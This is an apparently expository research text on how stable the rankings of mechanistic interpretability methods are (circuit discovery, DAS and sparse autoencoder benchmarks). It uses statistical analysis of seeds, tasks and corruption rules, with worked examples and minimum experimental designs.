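In *CircuitKIT*, Seth and colleagues describe the EAP family as highly stable, which appears to contradict Méloux and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that CircuitKIT's comparison of methods on IOI uses a fixed number of nodes, whereas Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results count edges.

Two circuits can have identical nodes but different edges. Suppose one circuit has the edges A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, and another has A→C, A→D, B→C and B→D. Both contain the same four nodes, so the node overlap is 1. They share two of the six distinct edges, so the edge overlap is 0.33.

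Evaluating by nodes hides differences between circuits and makes an incomplete circuit look better than it is, as the copying circuits show on real models. The edges common to all five conditions made up 27–74% of a circuit's edges, depending on the model, but reached 48–91% of its nodes. When Makou and colleagues kept only these common edges, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept every outgoing edge of the nodes where the common edges start, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99.

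The cut-off also affects overlap. If two circuits each contain a random share $p$ of the components, their expected Jaccard index is about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.33 for half of the nodes but only 0.005 for 1% of the edges, so large node circuits overlap much more by chance than small edge circuits. A score threshold adds variation because the size of the circuit can change between runs. For example, a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 20 has a Jaccard index of 0.5 with it.

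Sample size also matters, because using four times as many prompts halves both the standard error of every average and the number of edges that can easily cross the cut-off. A fair test of the two claims would therefore need the same set of prompts and the same rule for choosing components. Until someone runs that test, it is possible that EAP finds much the same heads and MLPs each time but chooses different connections between them.

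### Score variation and rank variation

A ranking of methods can be stable even when the circuits they find overlap little. In the equal-size comparison by Makou and colleagues, the 15 ACDC circuits for Pythia-1.4B had an average accuracy of 0.88, and the 15 EAP-IG circuits averaged 0.02. With an average that low, no single EAP-IG circuit can have scored above about 0.4, while every ACDC circuit scored above 0.7. ACDC therefore won in all 15 cases, although two of its circuits from the same band typically overlapped by less than 0.4.

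Edge Pruning also selected different edges from different random starting points, while its faithfulness stayed steady. For EAP-IG on IOI in the base Llama, the bootstrap gave an average error of 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an average overlap of only 0.39. A standard deviation of 0.05 would be small compared with the gap between ACDC and EAP-IG in Pythia-1.4B, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two methods whose errors differ by 0.02.

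Some of the variation in scores comes from the formula for faithfulness, which divides by the full model's effect. On some prompts, that effect is close to zero. On one such prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more edges.

Suppose the full model has effects of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit's effects are each 0.4 lower, at 3.6 and −0.3. Dividing the circuit's effect by the model's on each prompt gives faithfulness values of 0.9 and −3, and their average distance from 1 is 2.05. Adding up the effects before dividing gives a faithfulness of 3.3/4.1, or 0.80, which is 0.20 from 1. Wu and colleagues recommend adding first, as Hanna and colleagues did. If the researcher divides first, a single prompt with a small effect can decide which method ranks first.

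Testing whether a ranking is stable requires scoring several methods on the same resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues report how much errors vary under resampling, but only for EAP-IG. They ran their other configurations once each. Wu and colleagues come closer by comparing two methods on the same four samples, and which method scores higher on faithfulness depends on the task.

Comparing methods on the same samples matters because hard prompts tend to lower every method's score at once. Suppose method A scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75 on three samples, and method B scores 0.78, 0.68 and 0.73. Each method's scores span 0.10, but A beats B by 0.02 on every sample. Separate error bars for the two methods would largely overlap and suggest a tie.

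## Feature methods across tasks and counterfactual sets

Circuit methods usually treat a component's output as a unit, but one activation vector can hold several pieces of information. Feature methods are meant to find the part of the vector that holds one of them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks feature methods in a separate track, which reuses most of the circuit track's tasks and adds RAVEL, a set of questions about the continent, country and language of cities.

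### Searching inside a single vector

Mueller and colleagues start from a simple algorithm that the model might follow and choose one of its variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. Each method then searches for features (dimensions or directions of the activation vector) that play the role of this variable.

The full-vector baseline uses the whole vector. A learned mask selects individual dimensions (neurons) and is trained with the algorithm's answers as labels. The same kind of mask can also select principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained with the same labels but learns new directions for each variable instead of choosing from existing ones.

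Suppose a vector has two neurons, and the model stores the variable in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. The vector is (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 5) on the corrupted one. Transferring only the variable means raising the sum from 4 to 6 and leaving the difference at 2, which gives (4, 2). A neuron mask can't produce this vector. Replacing the first neuron gives (1, 1), replacing the second gives (3, 5), and replacing both gives (1, 5), which has the right sum but a different difference. DAS can learn the diagonal direction and change only the sum.

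### Scoring a method on the carried 1

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the same replacement. In one example, the clean prompt is 17 + 25 and the corrupted prompt is 30 + 47. The algorithm carries a 1 for the clean prompt, because 7 + 5 = 12, but not for the corrupted one. Replacing only this carry with 0 therefore changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32.

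The researcher makes the matching change in the model by patching only the selected features. The patch succeeds if the model answers 32. If the model still answers 42, the patch had no effect on the answer, and if it answers 77, the features carried the whole sum.

### How the order changes between variables

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers and the rules for making corrupted prompts. "Position" is the place of the correct option in the list, and "answer" is its label. The PCA and SAE columns show results for masks over principal components and SAE features.

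| Task and variable | Gemma: DAS | Neuron mask | PCA | SAE | Llama: DAS | Neuron mask | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, answer | **88** | 82 | 78 | 70 | **88** | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| ARC Easy, position | **76** | 63 | 64 | 54 | **74** | 69 | 72 | 55 |
| Addition, carry | 31 | **33** | 32 | 32 | **54** | 47 | 37 | 38 |
| Multiple choice, answer | **95** | 89 | 63 | 76 | **90** | 85 | 49 | 74 |
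| Multiple choice, position | **79** | 56 | 55 | 48 | **78** | 57 | 65 | 56 |
| City, continent | **75** | 63 | 63 | 64 | **69** | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| City, country | **57** | 50 | 51 | 48 | **54** | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| City, language | **63** | 53 | 52 | 52 | **60** | 57 | 49 | 48 |

DAS ranks first in 15 of the 16 combinations of variable and model, far more consistently than any circuit method led on CPR in the original benchmark. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma, where DAS comes last. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results for this variable as no better than chance, so the order there means little. They suggest that Llama does better on this variable because its tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as one token.

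The ranking below DAS is less stable. The neuron mask beats the SAE mask in 14 of the 16 combinations, but it beats PCA in only 10 and loses to it in 5. In Llama, PCA leads the SAE mask by 17 points on the position variable in ARC Easy but trails it by 25 on the answer variable in multiple choice.

Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA does badly on multiple choice because the task has only about 100 training questions. The small training set can't be the whole explanation, since PCA beats the SAE mask on the position variable with the same questions. The two variables may need very different numbers of directions. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 directions for position and half of the residual stream, more than a thousand, for the answer. A few hundred examples can supply enough principal components for the position but not for the answer.

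DAS's lead is also smaller if each method is scored only at its best layer. It then leads alone in nine of the 16 combinations and ties for first in three. It still leads alone on the four position variables, but on the ARC Easy answer in Gemma it drops to third with 94%, behind the neuron mask (99%) and PCA (98%).

The IOI results come from GPT-2 small and use the squared error of a predicted logit difference, so lower is better. DAS is best on the position of the repeated name, with an error of 1.93 compared with 2.00 for PCA. On the name itself, PCA's error is 0.01 lower than that of DAS.

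### Newer scores and two variants of DAS

Arad and colleagues list newer scores for the same methods on addition, multiple choice and the city questions. DAS keeps its rank, but the order of the methods below it changes. On all six city variables, the newer scores rank DAS first, followed by the neuron mask, the SAE mask and PCA. In the original scores, the SAE mask beat PCA on only one of the six. On the position variable for multiple choice in Llama, PCA originally scored 65 and the neuron mask 57, but PCA now scores 53 and the neuron mask 66. Gaps of this size between the lower methods are therefore weak evidence of how they will rank in another evaluation.

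One team entered two extensions of DAS in the 2025 shared task. Both add a non-linear function during training, and one also adds a small MLP. In Llama, the extensions beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on the city variables. The version with the MLP beat DAS by only 1 and 4 points on the two multiple-choice variables, and the simpler version scored 1 point below DAS on the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find variables the model doesn't contain, so the gains on the city variables need further checks.

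### Counterfactual sets that separate two variables

Mueller and colleagues call the corrupted prompts in this track counterfactual inputs. A counterfactual set is a group of these inputs made by one rule, and some sets can't be used to distinguish two variables. Suppose a multiple-choice question has the labels A to D and the correct option, "brown", is fourth, so the answer is D. The table shows the expected output after replacing each variable.

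| Change in the corrupted prompt | Its own answer | Expected after replacing position | Expected after replacing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown" moves to second place | B | B | B |
| labels become W, X, Y, Z | Z | D | Z |
| both | X | B | X |

Swapping the full vector in a late layer makes the model give the corrupted prompt's own answer. That output is correct for the answer variable on all three counterfactual sets, but correct for position only on the first. Consistent with this, the full vector in its best layer scores 100% on the answer variable in both Gemma and Llama, as good as DAS or slightly better. On position, its best score is 69% in both models, while DAS reaches 96% in Gemma and 93% in Llama. A benchmark that used only the first set would give little reason to prefer DAS.

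The addition task mixes two sets in equal parts, one with random sums and one that changes the carry while keeping much else fixed. The second set, for example, pairs 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. Replacing only the carry should change the first answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a method that copies everything would pass without isolating the carry. On random sums, copying everything almost always fails, while changing nothing succeeds about half the time because half of the pairs have the same carry.

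If the other pairs in the second set resemble this example, a method that changes nothing should score about 25% overall, and a method that copies everything should score about 50%. This would explain the scores near 30% in Gemma. In Llama, the full vector reaches 45% in its best layer and DAS reaches 65%, so DAS seems to isolate some of the carry. A ranking on the second set alone could be quite different, since the full vector might score close to 100%.

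In an appendix, Mueller and colleagues separate the results for the country variable in Gemma by counterfactual set. One set consists of questions about a city's attributes, and the other of Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. In layers 18 and 19, DAS reaches high accuracy on the questions and generally scores lower on the Wikipedia sentences. The full vector stays around or below 50% on the Wikipedia sentences at every layer. DAS ranks above the full vector on both sets. The plots leave out the three masks, whose rankings change most often between tasks.

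### Sparse autoencoder designs in SAEBench

The feature track uses existing SAEs, but researchers also rank SAE designs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight evaluations. The original ReLU design penalises large feature activations. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of features must give a rough reconstruction on its own.

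The order depends on the evaluation and on how many features are active at once.

| Evaluation | Active features | Order in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | under 100 | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing, ReLU |
| Reconstruction | 100 to 500 | most designs about equal; P-annealing and ReLU behind |
| Five tests of concept detection and separation | 40 to 200 | Matryoshka generally first |
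| Detecting a concept from one feature | over 200 | ReLU first |

Matryoshka moves from fifth to first when the evaluation changes from reconstruction to separating concepts. One of the five tests is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which deletes a few features to stop a classifier from relying on, for example, gender when it should predict a profession. As the dictionary grows from 4,000 to 65,000 features, SCR scores fall for most designs but generally rise for Matryoshka, so its lead also depends on dictionary size.

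Matryoshka's advantage on SCR, one of the main results from Gemma, also disappears in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how closely the SAEBench scores agree when ranking SAEs. The average Spearman's rho between pairs of scores was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. The choice of evaluation therefore matters most when comparing small changes to an existing design, and most improvements to SAEs are of this kind.

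### Rerunning the evaluation and retraining the autoencoder

SAE rankings depend on at least two kinds of seed. One is the evaluation seed, which affects the score of a finished SAE, for example through the choice of test data. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE and calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that counts as reliable. For detecting a concept from one feature, this threshold was 0.035 with the original five datasets and 0.004 with a newer test on 113 datasets. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes features for one class and checks whether other classes stay intact. When deleting 50 features, its threshold was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

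Changing the training seed changes the SAE itself, and can change which variant ranks first. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. The same variant came first under all three seeds on nine scores and under two of the three on 16, while a different variant came first each time on the other nine. If the winners were random, all three seeds would agree on about two scores and all disagree on about 13. The rankings therefore have some real consistency, but much of it is in the reconstruction scores, four of which gave the same order under every seed. On SCR with ten deleted features, the average rho between seeds was −0.20, which with only four variants is no evidence of a consistent order.

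The three seeds cover only variants of one design. Chanin trained the four very different SAEs once each because retraining them would have cost too much, so the seed results don't show how often Matryoshka would lose its lead over BatchTopK.

### Different features with similar scores

Retraining changes the features more than these scores suggest. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder direction (which detects the feature) and its decoder direction (which writes it back) were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Even among nine SAEs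 for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others.

SAE designs rank differently again when compared by stability across training seeds. In GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did, although TopK reconstructs activations better than either in SAEBench. This difference between designs may help explain the more reassuring result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reports that its training runs were robust to two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work with high overlap used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

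Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable to the 42%, because they used a different model and a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

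The unstable features, which rarely recur across runs, have little effect on reconstruction. Deleting them harmed reconstruction much less than deleting stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features also occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed. In two dimensions, for example, one SAE might describe a region with a horizontal and a vertical direction and another with two diagonals, so both can reconstruct the same vectors without sharing a feature. A method's score can stay the same while its explanation changes, as with circuits under resampling.

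For the SAE column in the feature track, Mueller and colleagues used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed. On the ARC Easy answer in Gemma, the SAE mask scores 12 points below the neuron mask, and a dictionary trained from a different seed might not reverse that order. On the city variables in Gemma, the two are within two points, so a different seed could easily reverse it. The track also doesn't include the variation in DAS scores across training seeds, although DAS starts from random directions.

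### Less data and different data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) extends the SAEBench comparisons to four SAE designs and three language models. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. Reconstruction was nearly as good with much less data, but the features differed. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features from the 500-million-token run, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

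SAEs trained on more data didn't always rank higher. Those trained on less data often did better on absorption, which tests whether one feature covers a whole concept or leaves some cases to other features. On automated interpretability, where a language model describes a feature and then predicts when it will be active, the ranking by amount of training data changed with the number of active features and the dictionary size.

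Ghosh and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting the same amount of training data. Random sampling gave better reconstruction, but choosing activations as different from one another as possible gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of the matched comparisons. Like the choice of design, the choice of training data can therefore reverse a ranking, so a comparison of two designs has to use the same amount of data, selected in the same way.

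## How many tasks, corruptions and seeds a ranking claim needs

Changing the task, the corrupted prompt or the seed can change which method ranks first, so researchers need to choose which of these to vary and repeat the comparison before they trust it. Rerunning the same two tasks with new seeds gives a precise result for those tasks, but little evidence of how the methods would rank on a third.

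### The parts of a score difference

Suppose a researcher runs methods A and B on the same task, with the same corruption rule, seed and test prompts, and subtracts B's score from A's. The difference for task $t$, corruption rule $k$ and seed $s$ is a sum of five parts:

$$D_{tks} = \mu + a_t + b_{tk} + c_{tks} + e_{tks}$$

$\mu$ is the mean gap over all the tasks the claim covers. The task effect $a_t$ is how much more task $t$ favours A than the average task does, and $b_{tk}$ is how much more corruption rule $k$ favours A than the average rule for that task does. The seed effect $c_{tks}$ comes from drawing the search prompts or, for methods that train a mask, from the training run. The last term is noise from testing on a limited number of prompts. Difficulty that a task adds equally for both methods doesn't affect $D$, because the subtraction cancels it.

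Suppose the mean gap is 0.20, but this task favours B by 0.15 and the corruption rule favours A by 0.05. Each run will then give a gap of about 0.10, varying slightly with the seed and the prompts. The average over a thousand seeds will be very close to 0.10, still half the true mean gap.

To get the variance of the overall average, assume that the effects are independent and that the researcher uses $T$ tasks, $K$ corruption rules per task, $S$ seeds per rule and $n$ fresh test prompts per run. The average contains $T$ different task effects, $TK$ corruption effects, $TKS$ seed effects and $TKSn$ prompts. The variance of an average of independent values is their variance divided by their number, so

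$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{TK} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{TKS} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TKSn}$$

More tasks ($T$) reduce every term, more corruption rules reduce all but the first, and more seeds reduce only the last two. If every run on a task uses the same test prompts, as in most benchmarks, extra seeds don't reduce the prompt noise.

### Two tasks with 100 seeds against ten tasks with three

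None of the comparisons of circuit methods described so far estimates all four variances, so the next example uses invented values of 0.04 for tasks, 0.01 for corruption rules, 0.01 for seeds, and 0.0025 for the prompt noise in one run. The standard error is the square root of $\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)$. The last column gives the smallest average gap that would be significant at the 5% level in a t-test on the task averages.

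| Design | Runs per method | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks, 1 rule, 100 seeds | 200 | 0.158 | 2.01 |
| 10 tasks, 1 rule, 3 seeds | 30 | 0.074 | 0.17 |
| 10 tasks, 3 rules, 1 seed | 30 | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| 30 tasks, 1 rule, 1 seed | 30 | 0.046 | 0.09 |

Ten tasks with three seeds each have less than half the standard error of two tasks with 100 seeds each, with about a seventh of the runs. With unlimited seeds, the standard error for two tasks would still be 0.158. The last column differs much more because the researcher also has to estimate the spread between tasks from the data. Two tasks provide only one difference for that estimate, so the t-test requires a gap of almost 13 standard errors.

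Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, derived the same limit for ordinary machine learning. If single runs have variance $V$ and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As $k$ grows, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs approaches $\rho V$ instead of zero. In the invented example, $V$ is 0.0625, and two runs that share a task and a corruption rule have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.05/0.0625, or 0.8. The mean of a hundred such runs is about as precise as the mean of 1.25 independent runs.

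In experiments on five image, text and protein tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that up to 100 training runs varying only the starting weights were at best as informative as two runs in which everything varied, including the data and the tuning. Resampling the data caused more variation than any other single source, and the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. They recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. For circuit methods, this would mean changing the corruption rule and the prompts whenever the seed changes.

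Extra seeds can still be worthwhile when new tasks are expensive. If adding a task costs as much as $c$ runs, the best number of seeds per task for a fixed budget is

$$S = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{variance within a task}}{\text{variance between tasks}}}$$

With one corruption rule per task, counted as part of the task, the invented variances are 0.0125 within a task and 0.05 between tasks. If preparing a task costs as much as 100 runs, five seeds per task is best. Money for more seeds would be better spent on another task.

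### Choosing a subset of tasks

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible subset of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one another, so a small change could easily reorder them. But two subsets of four tasks share two tasks on average, so subsets with no tasks in common would probably disagree more.

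The same exercise can be done with the benchmark's CPR scores for Llama, which cover seven non-random methods and five tasks, counting the two parts of ARC separately. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on seven of the ten pairs of tasks, and NAP-IG has the best on the other three, which all include multiple choice. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on all ten sets of three tasks. Its first place on average is therefore fairly safe within these five tasks, but the scores don't show how often a new task would resemble multiple choice.

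### One real test with eleven cells or four tasks

EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations are harder to separate. The table gives the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs minus that of EAP-IG-activations, from the public scores of Mueller and colleagues.

| Task | Gap in each model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 0.03, Qwen 0.00, Gemma 1.13, Llama 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen 0.39, Gemma 0.07, Llama 0.26 | 0.24 |
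| ARC, both parts | Gemma −0.17, Llama 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.17 |

A paired t-test divides the average gap by its standard error. The 11 gaps have an average of 0.262 and a standard deviation of 0.352, so

$$t = \frac{0.262}{0.352/\sqrt{11}} = 2.47$$

With 11 independent values there are 10 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of values), and $t$ has to exceed 2.23 for significance at 5%. The difference passes. The four task averages have a mean of 0.208 and a standard deviation of 0.166, which gives

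$$t = \frac{0.208}{0.166/\sqrt{4}} = 2.50$$

This is almost the same $t$, but with three degrees of freedom the threshold is 3.18, so the difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from −0.06 to 0.47.

The result also depends on whether ARC counts as one task or two. The next table includes both options and repeats the calculation for the private test set.

| Unit of analysis | Public: t | Public: p | Private: t | Private: p |
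|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cells | 2.47 | 0.033 | 1.84 | 0.096 |
| 4 tasks | 2.50 | 0.087 | 2.37 | 0.098 |
| 5 tasks, ARC counted as two | 2.85 | 0.046 | 2.34 | 0.079 |

On the public set, splitting ARC makes the difference significant again. But counting the two parts as independent is hard to justify, because they have the same format and corruption rules and differ mainly in difficulty. On the private set, the difference is not significant in any of the three versions, although some private CPR scores may contain errors.

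The gaps show no sign of a task effect for this pair of methods. They vary more between models on the same task than their averages vary between tasks, mostly because of the gap of 1.13 for IOI in Gemma. An analysis of variance, which puts both kinds of variation on a common scale, gives 0.06 between tasks and 0.15 within them. If tasks had no effect, we would expect the two values to be equal. But we could easily miss a real effect with only four tasks, so these results don't justify treating the cells as independent.

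The 11 cells share models as well as tasks, and five of them come from Llama. A claim that covers several models needs another term in the variance formula, and only testing more models can reduce that term. EAP-IG-inputs therefore probably leads EAP-IG-activations on tasks and models outside the benchmark too, but these results don't establish it.

### Counting wins

Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that the sample size in such a test is the number of datasets, however many examples each one contains. He also warns against using the t-test on only a few datasets. The test assumes that a gap of a given size means the same thing on every dataset, which is doubtful for CPR, since scores reach 3.20 on IOI and stay below 1 on arithmetic. It also assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, and four values are too few to check that.

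The sign test avoids these assumptions by counting only wins. If two methods are equally good, each task is a coin toss, and the probability that one of them wins all $T$ tasks is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^T$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the fact that either method could win by chance. Five wins out of five give $p = 0.0625$ and six out of six give 0.031, so a two-sided test at 5% needs at least six tasks, and with exactly six, the same method must win them all. Demšar's table of critical values for the two-sided test lists five out of five as significant, but this is the threshold for a one-sided test, which is only valid if the researcher decided in advance which method should win.

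Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. In 1,000 simulated comparisons on ten datasets each, it detected differences more often than the t-test in nearly all cases, and the sign test detected them least often. With five tasks, though, its p-value can't go below 0.0625. EAP-IG-inputs wins on all four task averages, so the sign test and Wilcoxon's test both give 0.125. If the 11 cells count as independent, the sign test gives 0.021 and Wilcoxon's test 0.014.

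Demšar argues against counting only the tasks on which the difference is significant by itself. He gives an example in which one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of these wins but not all 1,000. For a claim about methods in general, small wins on many tasks are better evidence than one large win on a single task.

Ranking many methods requires still more tasks, because seven methods form 21 pairs and some will differ significantly by chance. One remedy is the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks and calls two of $k$ methods different only if their ranks differ by at least

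$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6T}}$$

For seven methods, $q$ is 2.949 at the 5% level. With four tasks, the critical difference is 4.5 places, and the largest possible difference in average rank is 6. It would take 21 tasks to separate two methods whose average ranks differ by two places.

### Tasks needed for 80% power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. To estimate how many tasks would settle the comparison of the two EAP-IG versions, take the four-task results at face value, with a mean gap of 0.208 and a standard deviation of 0.166. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

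$$T \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.166^2}{0.208^2} = 5.0$$

This estimate is too low because it treats the standard deviation as known. The exact calculation for a t-test gives 79% power with seven tasks and 86% with eight, so eight tasks are needed.

However, four tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Assuming normally distributed gaps, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.62. The number of tasks needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so its relative uncertainty is even larger.

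| Assumed mean gap | Assumed standard deviation | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.21 | 0.17 | 8 |
| 0.21 | 0.62 | about 70 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | about 25 |

The last row is there because the gap may also be an overestimate. Researchers tend to follow up the comparisons that looked most promising, and those are more likely to have benefited from luck. Eight tasks is therefore a starting point, and a researcher who has that many should recalculate the spread before deciding whether to stop.

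To plan with the sign test, a researcher has to guess how often method A really wins. If it wins on 90% of all tasks, six tasks give only a 53% chance of six wins, but 12 tasks give an 89% chance of a significant result. If it wins on 75%, the researcher needs about 30 tasks. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, though they apply it to repeated runs on one task.

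### Test prompts and templates

The prompt term usually needs the least attention, because generating more IOI sentences costs almost nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this term. (Evan Miller works at Anthropic and is not the Miller behind the study of faithfulness metrics.) The paper treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set and recommends analysing the difference between two systems question by question. With standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ and a correlation of $r$ between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference is

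$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If both standard errors are 0.02, the difference has a standard error of 0.028 when $r$ is 0 and 0.009 when $r$ is 0.9. Two closely related circuit methods probably do poorly on the same prompts, so pairing should greatly reduce the standard error of their difference.

In Miller's main example, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions. The number should be 727, because the example uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference when it should be 1/12. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and with a correlation of 0.5 the difference has the same variance. By the same formula, a difference of about 11 points is detectable with the 50 questions in the benchmark's multiple-choice test.

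These formulas assume independent questions. When several questions concern the same text, their scores tend to be correlated, and Miller found that correcting for this made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. Circuit benchmarks have the same problem when prompts share a template. Mueller and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 43 templates and their arithmetic questions from six. If scores on prompts from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, 1,000 IOI sentences would give about as much information as 310 independent ones, and 1,000 arithmetic questions about as much as 57. Circuits do differ between templates, so adding templates may help more than adding prompts.

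Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to run the circuit search on many bootstrap samples and report how much the results vary. This measures how much the results depend on which prompts were drawn, which is useful for every kind of claim. It can't measure the variance due to the task or the corruption rule, because both are the same in every bootstrap sample.

### Chosen tasks and sampled tasks

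A serious objection is that the formula treats tasks as random draws, but nobody chooses interpretability tasks at random. Mueller and colleagues chose theirs deliberately, and they describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. On this view, if IOI and arithmetic are the tasks that matter, the spread between them is a fact about the methods and not a source of error.

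For claims about named tasks, the objection is right. "A has a higher average CPR than B on these two tasks, with these corruption rules" is a statement about $\mu$ plus the effects of those particular tasks and rules. The task and corruption terms drop out of the variance, leaving

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{TKS} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TKSn}$$

With the invented variances, the standard error is now 0.008 for two tasks with 100 seeds and 0.020 for ten tasks with three seeds. The two-task design is more precise here, although it was nearly useless for a general claim.

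A stronger claim about named tasks is that A beats B on every one of them. Averages can't support it, since a large win on one task can hide a loss on another. Bouthillier and colleagues point to a procedure that Dror and colleagues proposed in 2017, which tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests and accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset. They note that it works well with few datasets, where tests across datasets have little power. But every test has to succeed, and five independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 72% more prompts or seeds per task, even before the correction for multiple tests.

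The objection fails when someone uses the result to choose a method for a new task, such as when picking a default for a software library. The new task has its own effect $a_t$, and the only evidence about its likely size is the spread among the tasks already tested. Those tasks were not a random sample, which makes the prediction weaker. Researchers favour tasks that small models can do and that have a simple corrupted prompt, so the measured spread is probably too small. For a general claim, the formula is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

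Random sampling is possible within a narrower family of tasks. A researcher could list a few hundred sentence templates for subject-verb agreement, or a few hundred short programs, and choose 20 of them at random. The formula would then apply exactly, but only to claims about that family.

Another option is to pick a small set of tasks that reproduces the ranking on a large set. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats the choice of datasets as a selection problem with this aim. However, the chosen tasks may be overfitted to existing methods. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a greedy, data-driven choice of tasks reached a rank correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark but only 0.48 on another and 0.56 on a third. The paper attributes the lower correlations to overfitting when the set of agents changes, although every selection strategy did worse on the benchmark with 0.48.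 Similarly, a carefully chosen set of tasks could stop reproducing the full ranking when a new circuit method is added.

### Minimum designs for three kinds of claim

The designs below follow from the sign test and the power calculations above, and none of the cited works proposes them. Each design compares two methods on one model.

| Claim | Tasks | Corruption rules per task | Seeds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
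| A beats B on a named task with a named corruption rule | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A beats B on a named task, whichever reasonable rule is used | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| A beats B on tasks in general | 12, or 6 if A wins them all | 1 | 1 |

In the first two designs, A has to win every time, which gives a p-value of 0.031. Each seed requires a new draw of search prompts and, for methods that train a mask, a new training run. All three designs need several hundred test prompts per run, spread over as many templates as possible.

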